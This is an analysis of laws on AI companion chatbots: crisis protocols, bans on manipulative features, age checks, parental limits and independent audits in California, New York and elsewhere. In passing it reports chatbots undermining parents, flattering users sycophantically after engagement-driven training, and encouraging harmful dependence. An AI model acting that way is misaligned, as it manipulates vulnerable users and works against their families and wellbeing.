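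The last step, contact with a parent or helpline, applies when the operator decides that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to himself or herself. Some reports say that Adam's Law then requires the operator to alert a parent. The enacted text, published by CalMatters, requires at least one of two actions:

- If the child's account is connected to a parent's, the operator notifies the parent as soon as practicable, unless doing so risks serious harm to the child. It must also tell the child that it is notifying the parent.
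- The operator gives the child a streamlined way to connect directly to 988, the American suicide and crisis line, or to an equivalent service.

An operator that provides a working 988 button can therefore comply without telling anyone. If the accounts aren't connected, only the button is available. It respects the privacy of a teenager whose parents are part of the problem, and it doesn't discourage others from confiding. But the child has to press it, and a teenager who has ignored dozens of referrals may ignore the button too. A parent who is told can take away pills or a weapon and stay in the room.

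The operator must tell children with linked accounts in advance that it may notify a parent. This is fair to the children, though some will respond by switching to another chatbot or an unlinked account.

A later duty applies if the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on" the child's conversations with the chatbot. The operator must then notify a parent, if practicable and if it hasn't already done so, and keep the relevant records for at least three years. "Based on" could mean that the conversations led to the harm, or only that the operator learned of it from them. The duty to keep records also applies after an alert to a parent, which should spare some families a dispute over whether the chats still exist.

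New York's S9051B contains no crisis protocol, although it bans outputs that endorse, promote or facilitate suicide. A separate New York law from 2025 already requires companion operators to detect suicidal users and refer them to help. S9051B's rule against using earlier health information could make that harder. If a girl told the chatbot on Monday that she was planning to kill herself, the bill doesn't expressly let it consider that on Wednesday. California avoids this problem by excluding information necessary for a child's safety from its definition of persistent conversational memory.

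### SB 243 and adult users

The lists of forbidden behaviour do little for adults, but SB 243's crisis protocol protects users of any age. A companion chatbot may not engage with users in California unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. The operator must also clearly notify users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was.

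From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes the number of crisis referrals they made. Washington's protocol covers adults as well, and operators there must publish the number of referrals. A high number could mean that a company has many users in distress, a sensitive detector or many false alarms.

Neither state requires the operator to contact anyone on an adult's behalf. For Zane Shamblin, who was 23, such a protocol would have required the operator to give him a referral and prevent replies that encouraged him. A duty to contact someone would be harder to carry out, because an operator may not know where an adult lives or whom to call, and a mistaken call to the police can cause harm.

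The case for extending the behaviour rules to adults is stronger for some rules than for others. Written testimony in The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* asked Washington to protect everyone from manipulative engagement techniques because many adults are vulnerable too. Allan Brooks is one example. Adults would lose almost nothing from a ban on simulated distress at goodbyes, but a ban on romance would take away something many of them have deliberately chosen, and the month-long trials provide little evidence to justify that.

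### The EU's ban on manipulation and China's rules

The European Union protects adults through a general ban. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or is meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

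These conditions exclude most of what the American lists cover. A guilt-inducing goodbye that keeps someone talking for another five minutes is manipulative, but the harm is hardly significant. Praise for a poor essay falls far below the threshold. A companion that persuaded a depressed user to stop taking medication so that they could "be together" might well meet it. Between these extremes, a regulator would have to show that months of flattery impaired someone's decisions, which raises the same problems of causation as a negligence suit. The EU's rule therefore forbids only a narrow range of conduct, although it protects a broad range of people. Since August 2026 the Act has also required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

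China has taken a more interventionist approach. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures for services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The final measures apparently followed in April 2026 and took effect in July, and may differ in detail from the draft.

The draft would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users psychologically or induce dependence. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. They would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They would also have to let users leave easily, which would rule out manipulating them into staying when they say goodbye. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a human would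 have to take over the conversation and try to reach a guardian or emergency contact.

The draft's requirement that staff take over conversations in a crisis goes well beyond California's choice between a parent and a helpline button, and it covers adults. It also requires companies to monitor every user's emotional state. The draft's restrictions on politically harmful content show how a government could use the same monitoring for other purposes. A smaller, practical objection is that a provider with hundreds of millions of users would need a very large trained staff to take over conversations quickly. The benefit could still be considerable, because someone in a crisis would reach a person without having to press anything.

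### Content or design

In the United States, the main legal objection to behaviour rules is that they restrict speech because of its content. Nobody can tell whether a reply contains disproportionate praise, for instance, without reading what it says. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to content-based restrictions, so the state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly drawn. Some of the rules also appear to favour one viewpoint, such as Adam's Law, which allows a chatbot to tell a child that it isn't conscious but not that it is.

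The leading precedent for the objectors is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. MediaPost's *NetChoice Seeks To Strike Down Nebraska Parental Consent* quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's statement that the government has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". The Court also rejected the state's research because it showed correlation at most. California or New York would likewise need evidence of causation, but the main chatbot trials recruited adults.

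The argument from users' rights in *Garcia* also applies here. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology gives the example of a government that dictates what chatbots may say about gender or marriage. New York's ban on "personal opinions" makes this concern plausible. It seems to stop a chatbot from telling a seventeen-year-old which of two candidates' arguments it finds more convincing, although the state was presumably targeting companionship.

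Supporters reply that these laws regulate product design. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet on New York's bill, says the bill prohibits unsafe features, and Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* calls the bill "design-based". This reply has some support in the courts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the trade group NetChoice had failed to show that algorithmic social media feeds are protected expression, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*.

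The argument works well for notifications and break reminders, which a company can change without changing what the chatbot says. It is much weaker for flattery. Regulating an algorithm that ranks other people's posts is quite different from regulating which words a chatbot may use, and a legislature can't turn words into design by calling them features. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court treated Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors as a restriction on speech as applied to a counsellor who only talked to her clients. A chatbot has no speech rights of its own, so the comparison isn't exact, but the case makes it harder for a state to defend a rule about words as a rule about design.

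States have a better argument for particular rules. Governments can ban false commercial claims, which supports the rule against claiming to be human and perhaps the one on purchases. Courts also allow states to require short factual disclosures, such as a notice that the user is talking to an AI. A referral to a crisis line is closer to such a disclosure than to a political message. Courts are most likely to strike down the bans on flattery, opinions and friendly questions, and because New York's and California's laws are severable, they could do so and keep the rest. A company that fails to convince a court in an injury suit that its chatbot's words count as speech can still object to a statute that lists what the chatbot may not say.

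Vagueness is a separate constitutional problem, because a law must give fair notice of what it forbids. MediaPost's *Tech Industry Blasts 'Blatantly Unconstitutional' Arkansas Social Media Law* reports that NetChoice called an Arkansas law on harmful social media features "hopelessly vague". New York's undefined term "flattery" is open to the same objection. California's "reasonable measures" standard reduces the unfairness of punishing honest mistakes, but it doesn't clarify "disproportionate".

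### Challenges so far

By early December 2026, apparently nobody had sued to block the behaviour rules of California, New York or Washington. The closest cases concern related laws. On 13 November, NetChoice sued New York over warning labels on social media, which *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes as forcing websites to speak for the state. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports another suit over New York's restrictions on addictive feeds for children. S9051B borrows its age checks from that law but also contains its own fallback rules.

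Companies have also challenged laws about AI itself. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over a Colorado law on AI in employment, housing and similar decisions, arguing that the law restricts how developers design their systems. In July, xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images.

Earlier cases about laws on children and social media don't clearly show how courts will rule. Most trial judges have blocked such laws at least in part, according to MediaPost, while the appeals courts for the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits have sided with the states. The Sixth Circuit also ruled for a state, Ohio, in June 2026, a decision that Masnick, in *Netchoice stories*, attributes to moral panic. Those laws mostly limit children's access to a platform, and a judge could uphold one while rejecting a list of forbidden sentences.

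Timing may decide whether a challenge can stop New York's law before it takes effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge in the Minnesota case refused a preliminary injunction largely because xAI sued nearly three months after the governor signed the law and only days before it took effect. xAI has appealed. Operators had only nine weeks between the signing of New York's law and its start on 1 January, and more than five of those weeks have passed.

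## Age checks and protections for minors

Most of the behaviour rules in California, New York and Washington protect only users under 18, so operators need some way to identify them. A legislature can decide how rigorous the age check should be separately from how strict the limits for minors should be, but a mistake about someone's age does far more damage when the limits are strict.

### Ways to check a user's age

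Age assurance covers every method of finding out whether a user is a minor. The cheapest is self-declaration, in which the user types a birth date or ticks a box. It reveals very little about the user, and a child can easily get past it by lying. A claim to be a minor is more believable than a claim to be an adult, because adults seldom pretend to be minors.

A phone's operating system or app store can also pass on the user's age. From January 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act will require operating systems to ask for an age when someone sets up an account, then send app developers the user's age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). The account holder doesn't have to prove the age. The signal works well if a parent sets up a child's phone and enters the correct age, but a child who sets up a laptop alone can enter any age, and every app then relies on it.

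For facial estimation, the user takes a selfie or a short video, and a model trained on faces of known ages estimates their age. Faces don't reliably show whether someone is just under or just over 18, so a service may set its cut-off several years higher and ask anyone who looks younger than that for other proof. An identity document is more reliable, especially if the service compares its photo with a selfie, but many teenagers and some adults don't have one.

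An operator can also predict age from how someone uses the service. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT, using factors such as the kinds of questions people ask, according to *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026). Conversations contain many clues, such as teenagers' mentions of homework and exams, but parents and teachers mention these too. New users also have little history on which to base a prediction.

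### When the protections start

California's SB 243 gives extra protections to users whom the operator "knows" to be minors. Eichen and Leong point out that many other state chatbot laws also depend on what the operator knows or has reason to know. A rule based only on actual knowledge gives an operator a reason not to ask users their age, because it owes a fourteen-year-old no extra protection until it learns how old she is.

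Adam's Law removes most of that incentive. Operators must either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everybody. An operator that determines ages starts with the signal from the operating system. If that fails, as it often will for someone using a web browser, the operator must reasonably determine that the user isn't a minor, which is the standard in California's 2024 social media law, SB 976. This part of Adam's Law appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the protections.

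California's attorney general has until the end of 2026 to finish the rules for that standard. The draft rules in the California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would require operators to use methods whose accuracy they can measure, let users appeal, and treat a known minor as a minor on both the app and the website. Eichen and Leong note that the draft does not allow self-declaration. A birth date typed into a chatbot's website would therefore not be enough, although California would accept one typed into a new phone.

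Protecting all users by default only partly avoids the need for age checks. According to the enacted text on CalMatters, the operator can't lift the default limits on time, memory and notifications until it has "actual knowledge" that a user isn't a child, so an adult who wants a ninety-minute conversation would have to prove her age.

The wording may also create a loophole. Most of the law's other duties, including risk assessments and audits, apply to operators that allow children "once age has been determined". A company that never determines anyone's age could argue that it is exempt from those duties. A court might well reject that argument, because accepting it would exempt a company that let in every child.

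New York's law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be a minor. It also forbids operators to provide unsafe features to anyone until they have used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a covered minor. These provisions seem at first to conflict, and the Business Council of New York State complained that an earlier draft imposed "two conflicting standards".

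But the two parts can work together. A user whose age nobody has checked gets the restricted chatbot, even if she is 45. If a seventeen-year-old passes an approved check as an adult, the operator seems not to be liable until it learns the user's real age.

| Law | What happens to a user whose age the operator hasn't checked |
|---|---|
| California SB 243 | No extra protection, unless the operator already knows the user is a minor |
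| Adam's Law | The operator must check or apply the children's protections |
| New York S9051B | The chatbot may not use any of the twelve unsafe features |
| GUARD Act, as amended in committee | No access to an AI companion |

### Missed minors and false alarms

Suppose a chatbot has one million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. Its age classifier finds 95% of the minors and wrongly flags 10% of the adults as minors, so it misses 5,000 minors and flags 90,000 adults. Almost half of the 185,000 people it flags are adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

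As with a crisis detector, the operator can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. The figures below are invented.

| Setting | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 80% of minors, flags 2% of adults | 20,000 | 18,000 | 18% |
| Finds 95% of minors, flags 10% of adults | 5,000 | 90,000 | 49% |
| Finds 99% of minors, flags 25% of adults | 1,000 | 225,000 | 69% |

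The best setting depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the chatbot only stops flattering them, 90,000 mistakes do little harm. If they lose access until they upload a passport, the same mistakes are a serious burden, and some adults will leave.

New York limits how often an age check may mistake minors for adults. In July 2026 the state's attorney general finished the age-check rules for its law on addictive social media feeds, which S9051B borrows. A method may wrongly pass at most 1% of children aged 8 to 13 as adults, but up to 15% of 17-year-olds, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). If 30,000 of the minors in the example were 17, as many as 4,500 of them could pass as adults within the limit. An accredited outside tester must certify each method every year. The limits don't cover adults mistaken for minors, so a company could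 meet them by flagging more adults.

The feed rules take effect on 25 January 2027, more than three weeks after the chatbot law. Until then, operators must follow interim rules in S9051B, which require a "reasonable" method but set no maximum error rate.

Few measurements of the accuracy of age checks have been published. In June 2025, ABC News in Australia reported early results from a government trial in which facial age estimation placed school students within 18 months of their true age only 85% of the time. A method with that accuracy can usually distinguish a ten-year-old from an adult, but not reliably a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. KGI (2025), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, warned New York's attorney general about high error rates for some methods.

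The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that OpenAI's age prediction had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, the service in the example would miss 12,000 minors instead of 5,000. OpenAI may have improved the system since then, but its August announcement of ChatGPT for Teens gives no error rate.

California's draft rules would make social media companies publish figures on how well their methods identify minors. If chatbot companies have to do the same, parents and regulators will be able to compare them.

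### Limits that only a parent can change

From July 2027, an operator that admits children in California must by default limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day across all its companion chatbots, and must turn off push notifications and persistent memory. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, and may relax any of the limits. If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay in place until the child turns 18. The operator must also let parents block the chatbot entirely for a child under 16.

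The rules on memory are looser for sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds. They can reopen an old conversation, as long as the operator doesn't use stored chats to build a lasting profile of them. The operator can also turn memory on by default for this age group if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safeguards, which could happen if memory brings back earlier conversations about risky topics.

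The best support for a session limit is OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. The exact limits are a guess, because none of the main trials compared different time limits, and even the heaviest users in Fang and colleagues' study averaged well under an hour a day. The daily limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager with accounts at three companies could still chat for six hours a day.

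Limits built into the software, such as a time limit, have an advantage over limits that parents must enforce themselves, because they don't depend on parents persuading the child. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a Texas case in which the parents of a seventeen-year-old with autism tried to restrict his use of a chatbot. When he told the chatbot about this, it reportedly replied, "I just have no hope for your parents."

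### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. The company automatically moves users to this version if they give an age in that range or if its system estimates that they are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot shouldn't use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It reminds teenagers to take breaks, and if they seem to want a shortcut on an assignment, it can suggest working through the problem instead.

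Parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours, during which their teenager can't use ChatGPT, and they receive alerts in a few high-risk situations. Ortutay reports that the teenager and the parent must both opt in to these controls. OpenAI's policy chief, Ann O'Leary, told her the company aimed to make the product safe even for teenagers whose parents don't use the controls.

That is the right aim, since many parents won't link an account, but it is less clear whether OpenAI has achieved it. Brendan Bouffard of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told The Journal that the changes might not be enough to address compulsive use and emotional dependence, and he warned parents against a "false sense of safety".

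OpenAI may have to change the product before July 2027. Its announcement doesn't mention a two-hour daily limit or turning memory off by default, and Eichen and Leong expect Adam's Law to cover some general assistants as well as companion apps. OpenAI gives a teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's its standard teen protections, while California will give her the strictest settings, which she won't be able to change herself. California's approach gives her a reason to link a parent's account, but also to claim to be 18.

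### Keeping minors out altogether

In November 2025, Character.AI began barring American minors from open-ended chats with its characters, and it later extended the policy to other countries. "We believe it is the right thing to do," Deniz Demir, the company's head of safety engineering, says in the ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous*.

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would impose a similar ban by federal law. The first version required accounts and age checks for almost every general-purpose chatbot, but the version that emerged from committee in May 2026 limits these duties to AI companions. Operators would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult, and check again periodically. Accepted proof would include an identity document, a credit card or an operating system account based on verified identification,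 but typing a birth date wouldn't be enough.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in April, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office. The bill has apparently not become law. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four child safety proposals in August that are separate from the bill or overlap with it. Several senators have called a rival House package "toothless".

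A ban needs a clear line between companions and assistants, and the amended bill doesn't quite provide one. It defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship and also shows affection, responds to emotional disclosures, or plays a lasting character. The same general assistant could meet this definition in its conversations with one lonely teenager but not with another. A company that wants to keep its teenage customers would be safest making its assistant colder.

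Excluding minors from a product prevents the harms they would encounter there. It also takes away the benefits, and a teenager who can't use a large company's chatbot may find a smaller one that doesn't check ages. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes blanket bans and age verification, and recommends parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls don't protect a child whose parents don't know about the app, and safeguards that apply only to children require the operator to know which users are children.

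Under Australian industry codes in force since March 2026, operators of companion chatbots that could produce sexually explicit or self-harm material must confirm that users are adults before giving them access to it. Facial age estimation, photo identification or a credit card check can be enough, but a ticked box is not. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. Australia's separate ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which began in December 2025, doesn't generally apply to standalone chatbots. A fifteen-year-old who can't have an Instagram account can therefore still talk every night to an AI companion that flatters her, as long as it avoids sexually explicit and self-harm material.

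### The argument for a line at 18

Supporters of these laws claim that some chatbot features harm some users. The evidence is fairly good for delusions and suicidal crises, and weaker for ordinary loneliness.

Supporters of special protections for minors also need to show that minors are at greater risk than adults, or less able to protect themselves. Teenagers' brains are still developing, and they have less experience with people who flatter them to get something. They also use these products a lot. Ortutay cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media in which more than 70% of American teenagers had turned to chatbots for companionship, but that figure doesn't measure harm. The claim about minors is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly on chatbots.

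The law lets adults make risky choices about their own lives, and it gives parents and the state more authority over children's choices. A limit that would be paternalistic for a 40-year-old may therefore be acceptable for a 14-year-old, even if both face the same risk. This is probably the strongest part of the argument for treating minors differently, because it doesn't depend on disputed psychology.

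Supporters also have to explain why the law should use age rather than each person's maturity. The practical answer is that a company can't interview millions of users, and testing their maturity would be more intrusive than checking their age.

Cutoffs are set at 18 for convenience and consistency. Parents' legal authority normally ends at that age, and identity documents and existing laws already use it. These reasons are not evidence that a chatbot becomes safer for someone when they turn 18, and they are compatible with looser limits for older teenagers, as California has partly recognised with its rules on memory.

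### A vulnerable adult and a mature seventeen-year-old

Protections based on age can miss adults who are in far more danger than most teenagers, such as a 25-year-old man who lives alone, has recently left hospital after a first episode of psychosis, and talks to a companion chatbot for five hours a night. Once the operator determines that he is an adult, Adam's Law does not require limits on his time or controls on the chatbot's memory. SB 243's crisis protocol covers him, but it responds to suicide and self-harm, which he may not mention. New York's law protects him only until he passes an age check, then allows the chatbot to flatter him and claim to love him.

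A girl a month short of her eighteenth birthday might use a general assistant for four hours a day to revise for exams. She has close friends and no interest in an AI companion. If the assistant counts as a companion chatbot in California, she loses two of those hours by default. She gets them back when she turns 18, although nothing else about her has changed.

Any fixed age limit will be wrong for some people, and moving it to 16 or 21 would only change which people. One of the girl's parents can link an account and lift the limit for her, if willing. The man has no comparable protection, so his case is the more serious problem. There are real cases like his. Zane Shamblin was 23, and the analysis for the California Legislature mentions a Belgian father in his thirties who killed himself after using a chatbot.

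Lawmakers could require operators to offer adults the same time limits and memory controls that minors get, as optional settings. This would respect adults' choices and cost little, but someone in the early stages of psychosis is unlikely to switch them on. Operators could instead step in when a conversation suggests danger, whatever the user's age. That would reach more of the people at risk, but operators would have to monitor every adult's state of mind.

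A two-hour usage limit is much harder to justify for adults than a ban on chatbot messages that make users feel guilty for leaving, because the usage limit would deprive a lonely adult of far more. Applying a limit only to users under 18 makes most sense when a competent adult might reasonably want to refuse it.

### Privacy and anonymity

An operator has to check adults too in order to find the minors. In the example with one million users, 90,000 adults would have to prove their age or accept a chatbot meant for children. The documents they send are valuable to thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had used to review disputes about age.

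Identity checks are particularly sensitive for chatbots because users ask about suicidal thoughts, illnesses, sexuality and crimes, and some will stop asking if their names are attached to their accounts. Operators can avoid requiring identity documents by predicting age from behaviour, but they then have to analyse what users write.

EFF (2025) argues that SB 976, the social media law whose standard Adam's Law borrows, unconstitutionally restricts every internet user's right to speak and to get information. Privacy groups disagree about this. EPIC (2025) wanted California to put privacy before accuracy and to allow age checks only when someone tries to use a regulated feature. EPIC (2026) welcomed the state's draft rules for protecting privacy and speech.

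EPIC also recommends zero-knowledge proofs. A trusted body that already knows someone's birth date issues a digital credential to the person's phone, which can then prove mathematically that its owner is over 18 without revealing a name or birth date. This can greatly reduce what the chatbot company learns, but it doesn't help people who have no credential, and it can't by itself show that the person holding the phone is its owner.

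New York's law requires operators to delete the information they collect for an age check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it. Under the interim rules, operators must also offer at least one method that works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. These requirements are sensible, though a user can't easily check that a company has deleted a selfie.

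### Young people who can't safely involve a parent

Parental controls depend on a parent who is willing to help and safe to ask. If a girl's stepfather abuses her, a linked account could expose the conversations she most needs to keep private.

Adam's Law handles this better than a rule requiring parental consent before a child can use a chatbot. It lets a teenager use one without linking an account to a parent's, and even when accounts are linked, an operator shouldn't alert a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. The GUARD Act would bar teenagers from AI companions even if their parents approved.

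A drawback of California's approach is that a seventeen-year-old without a cooperative parent cannot change the defaults. Apparently nobody can change them for emancipated minors, whom a court or statute has freed from their parents' control, because the law excludes these minors' parents from its definition of a parent but still allows only a parent to change the settings. A legislature could fix this by letting older teenagers adjust some limits themselves, or by giving that power to another trusted adult, such as a school counsellor.

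New York's feed rules and California's draft rules for social media require a company to get the minor's permission before it contacts a parent for consent. Adam's Law uses California's standard for determining age but doesn't clearly include the permission requirement.

### What *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* settled

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring proof of age on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court held that states may require this because minors have no constitutional right to see such material and the burden on adults is incidental. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, a more lenient test than strict scrutiny.

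The decision makes it much easier to defend age checks for sexually explicit chatbot conversations. It also rules out the broad claim that requiring adults to prove their age always violates the First Amendment.

The reasoning about age checks for pornography doesn't settle whether a state can require an age check before a chatbot offers an opinion, remembers a birthday or says something kind. Minors generally do have a right to hear such things, so a court could decide that that reasoning doesn't apply and use strict scrutiny instead. The risk is greatest for New York, because an adult who refuses the check loses these ordinary replies. If a court struck down the ban on flattery, the state would also lose that ban as a reason for checking ages.

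Lower courts have not settled whether states can require age checks for chatbots. The Ninth Circuit upheld California's SB 976 against NetChoice's challenge but treated the law's age checks as outside the case, according to Biometric Update's *California seeks input on bill applying age assurance rules to social media*. In March 2026 the same court lifted part of an injunction against an older California law on the design of children's services, apparently including its age-estimation rule, according to the legal database Ungovr. Lifting an injunction lets the state enforce a rule for now but doesn't establish that the rule is constitutional, and neither law was written for private conversations with a chatbot.

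## Independent audits of safety and engagement design

Parents can see that a chatbot offers time limits and alerts, but not how often the alerts fail, how many minors get past the age check, or what kinds of reply the company rewarded in training. Adam's Law gives a private auditor the job of checking for them. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only American law that requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots.

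### Audits and other kinds of scrutiny

In an audit, someone outside the company compares its practices with stated criteria and reports a conclusion that other people can rely on. The criteria can come from a statute, a technical standard or the company's own promises. People also use "audit" loosely for several other kinds of check.

| Kind of scrutiny | Who does it | What they can usually see | What they can do about a problem |
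|---|---|---|---|
| Company evaluation | The operator's staff, or experts it hires | Almost everything | Fix it, or release the product anyway |
| Audit | An outside firm, which the operator usually pays | Whatever the law or the contract opens to them | Report it |
| Inspection | A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Order changes or seek penalties |
| Outside research | Academics, journalists and campaigners | What an ordinary user sees | Publish it |

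Clinicians judged the answers in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, but the comparison was still a company evaluation because OpenAI decided what to test and what to publish.

Audits also differ in what they examine. A process audit checks whether the operator has sensible policies and follows them, while an outcome audit checks what the chatbot does or what happens to its users. Suppose an operator requires its chatbot to offer a crisis line whenever a teenager mentions suicide. A process auditor would confirm that the policy exists, that engineers test every new version against it and that somebody fixes the failures. The operator could pass this audit while its chatbot missed one in four of these teenagers, because its tests used only the most obvious wording. An outcome auditor would find these failures by talking to the chatbot or reading a sample of real conversations.

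The one real advantage of a process audit is that it goes out of date more slowly than a test of a particular model. Large companies replace their models several times a year, and a test of the old model is little guide to the new one. A company with a good system for finding failures should still be able to find them after the model changes.

Measuring a chatbot's effect on users is harder than measuring its replies, because an auditor can't tell from usage logs whether the chatbot changed users' wellbeing or their wellbeing changed how they used it. The auditor would need something like a randomised trial, which no statute requires.

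### What Adam's Law requires

Only operators that admit children need an audit every two years. The first is due by 1 January 2029 or before the first public release, whichever is later. The text on GovBuddy also requires an audit before any substantial modification if the operator's own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. An operator whose assessment finds no increase can therefore change its model many times between audits.

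The law defines the audit as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, and systems" needed for compliance. The auditor's report must describe the operator's policies on each requirement, its controls over matters such as default settings and children's data, and any material departures from the law. It must also assess whether senior staff have real responsibility for those controls.

The report must describe the operator's mitigations and document the tests the operator ran to see whether they worked, but it doesn't have to assess outcomes more directly than that. If those tests were poor, a conscientious auditor could run better ones, but the law doesn't require auditors to run any.

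The auditor is entitled to all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit, but the law has no explicit provision for access to the model itself, raw usage logs or interviews with engineers. The operator may restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on its premises, to protect trade secrets, users' privacy or security.

The operator then controls most of what other people learn from the audit. It receives the full report and writes a summary for the attorney general within 30 business days. One of its officers attests that the summary is accurate, but expressly not under penalty of perjury. A shorter public summary follows within 90 days of the operator receiving the report. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause, with reasonable redactions, and must keep it confidential. Showing cause may be difficult if the attorney general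 has seen only a reassuring summary.

Earlier drafts were much stronger. One would have required annual audits, directed the attorney general to write rules on auditors' independence, and allowed qualified researchers to see the reports in confidence, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Digests on CalMatters show that auditors would have sent their reports directly to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report on them from 2028. Even the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), a ballot measure that OpenAI had co-sponsored, called for operators' audit reports to go to the state.

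Operators with under $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, which makes some sense because an audit could cost a small company a large share of its income. But the exemption covers most specialist companion apps, probably including Replika and Chai, whose whole business is selling the kind of relationship that worried legislators. OpenAI, Google and Meta will need audits for any companion chatbots they open to children.

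### AB 1405 and the auditor's independence

Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section. Which one applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027.

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets dates for particular duties but apparently none for the act as a whole, so under California's usual rule the act will take effect on 1 January 2027. That is in time to meet the condition, so the second version will apply.

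The first version barred operators from influencing the auditor or tying the auditor's pay to the results, and required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The second version has none of these provisions. The official digest of Adam's Law still mentions certification under penalty of perjury, so many summaries probably will too.

AB 1405 replaces some of what the second version leaves out. It creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids a registered auditor to:

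- audit a company if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence
- audit its own work, such as a safety system it designed
- assign someone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months
- let its staff negotiate for a job with the company during the audit

An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but under the final text they can accept one the day after the audit ends.

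Registered auditors must also describe the limits of their audit, including any material gaps in their evidence or access. This description could be the most useful part of a chatbot audit, but it isn't clear that the operator has to include it in either summary.

AB 1405's independence rules bind only registered auditors, and nobody has to register until 1 January 2029, which is also the deadline for existing operators' first audits. An operator that finishes its audit in 2028 could apparently hire an unregistered firm and avoid those rules. The only remaining safeguard would be the phrase "independent third-party auditor" in Adam's Law's definition of an audit. A court could give that phrase some force, but an operator that wants a lenient first audit still has a reason to finish early. The state could largely close this gap by opening the register well before the deadline and treating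 audits by unregistered firms with suspicion.

### How to audit engagement design

An audit of engagement design would examine how a company decides what keeps people talking. Much of the evidence is in records that outside testers cannot see.

An auditor would first examine the training objectives, asking which signals went into the reward model and how much weight each had. Chai's researchers counted a reply as good if the user wrote back, and OpenAI added thumbs-up clicks to GPT-4o's training before its sycophantic update. Training records would show both choices, which users cannot see in a chat window. The auditor would also ask whether the objective included anything to counter these signals, such as a penalty for agreeing with a false belief.

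Companies also run product experiments, in which they show different versions of a feature to different users and keep the version that does best. The auditor would examine how the company defined "best". In a hypothetical example, a service with a million users tests a warmer tone. Average use rises from 20 to 22 minutes a day, but among the heaviest 1% of users it rises from 180 to 260 minutes, so those 10,000 people account for 40% of the extra time. A company that looks only at the average would miss this, but an auditor with the full results could find it and ask why the company hadn't checked.

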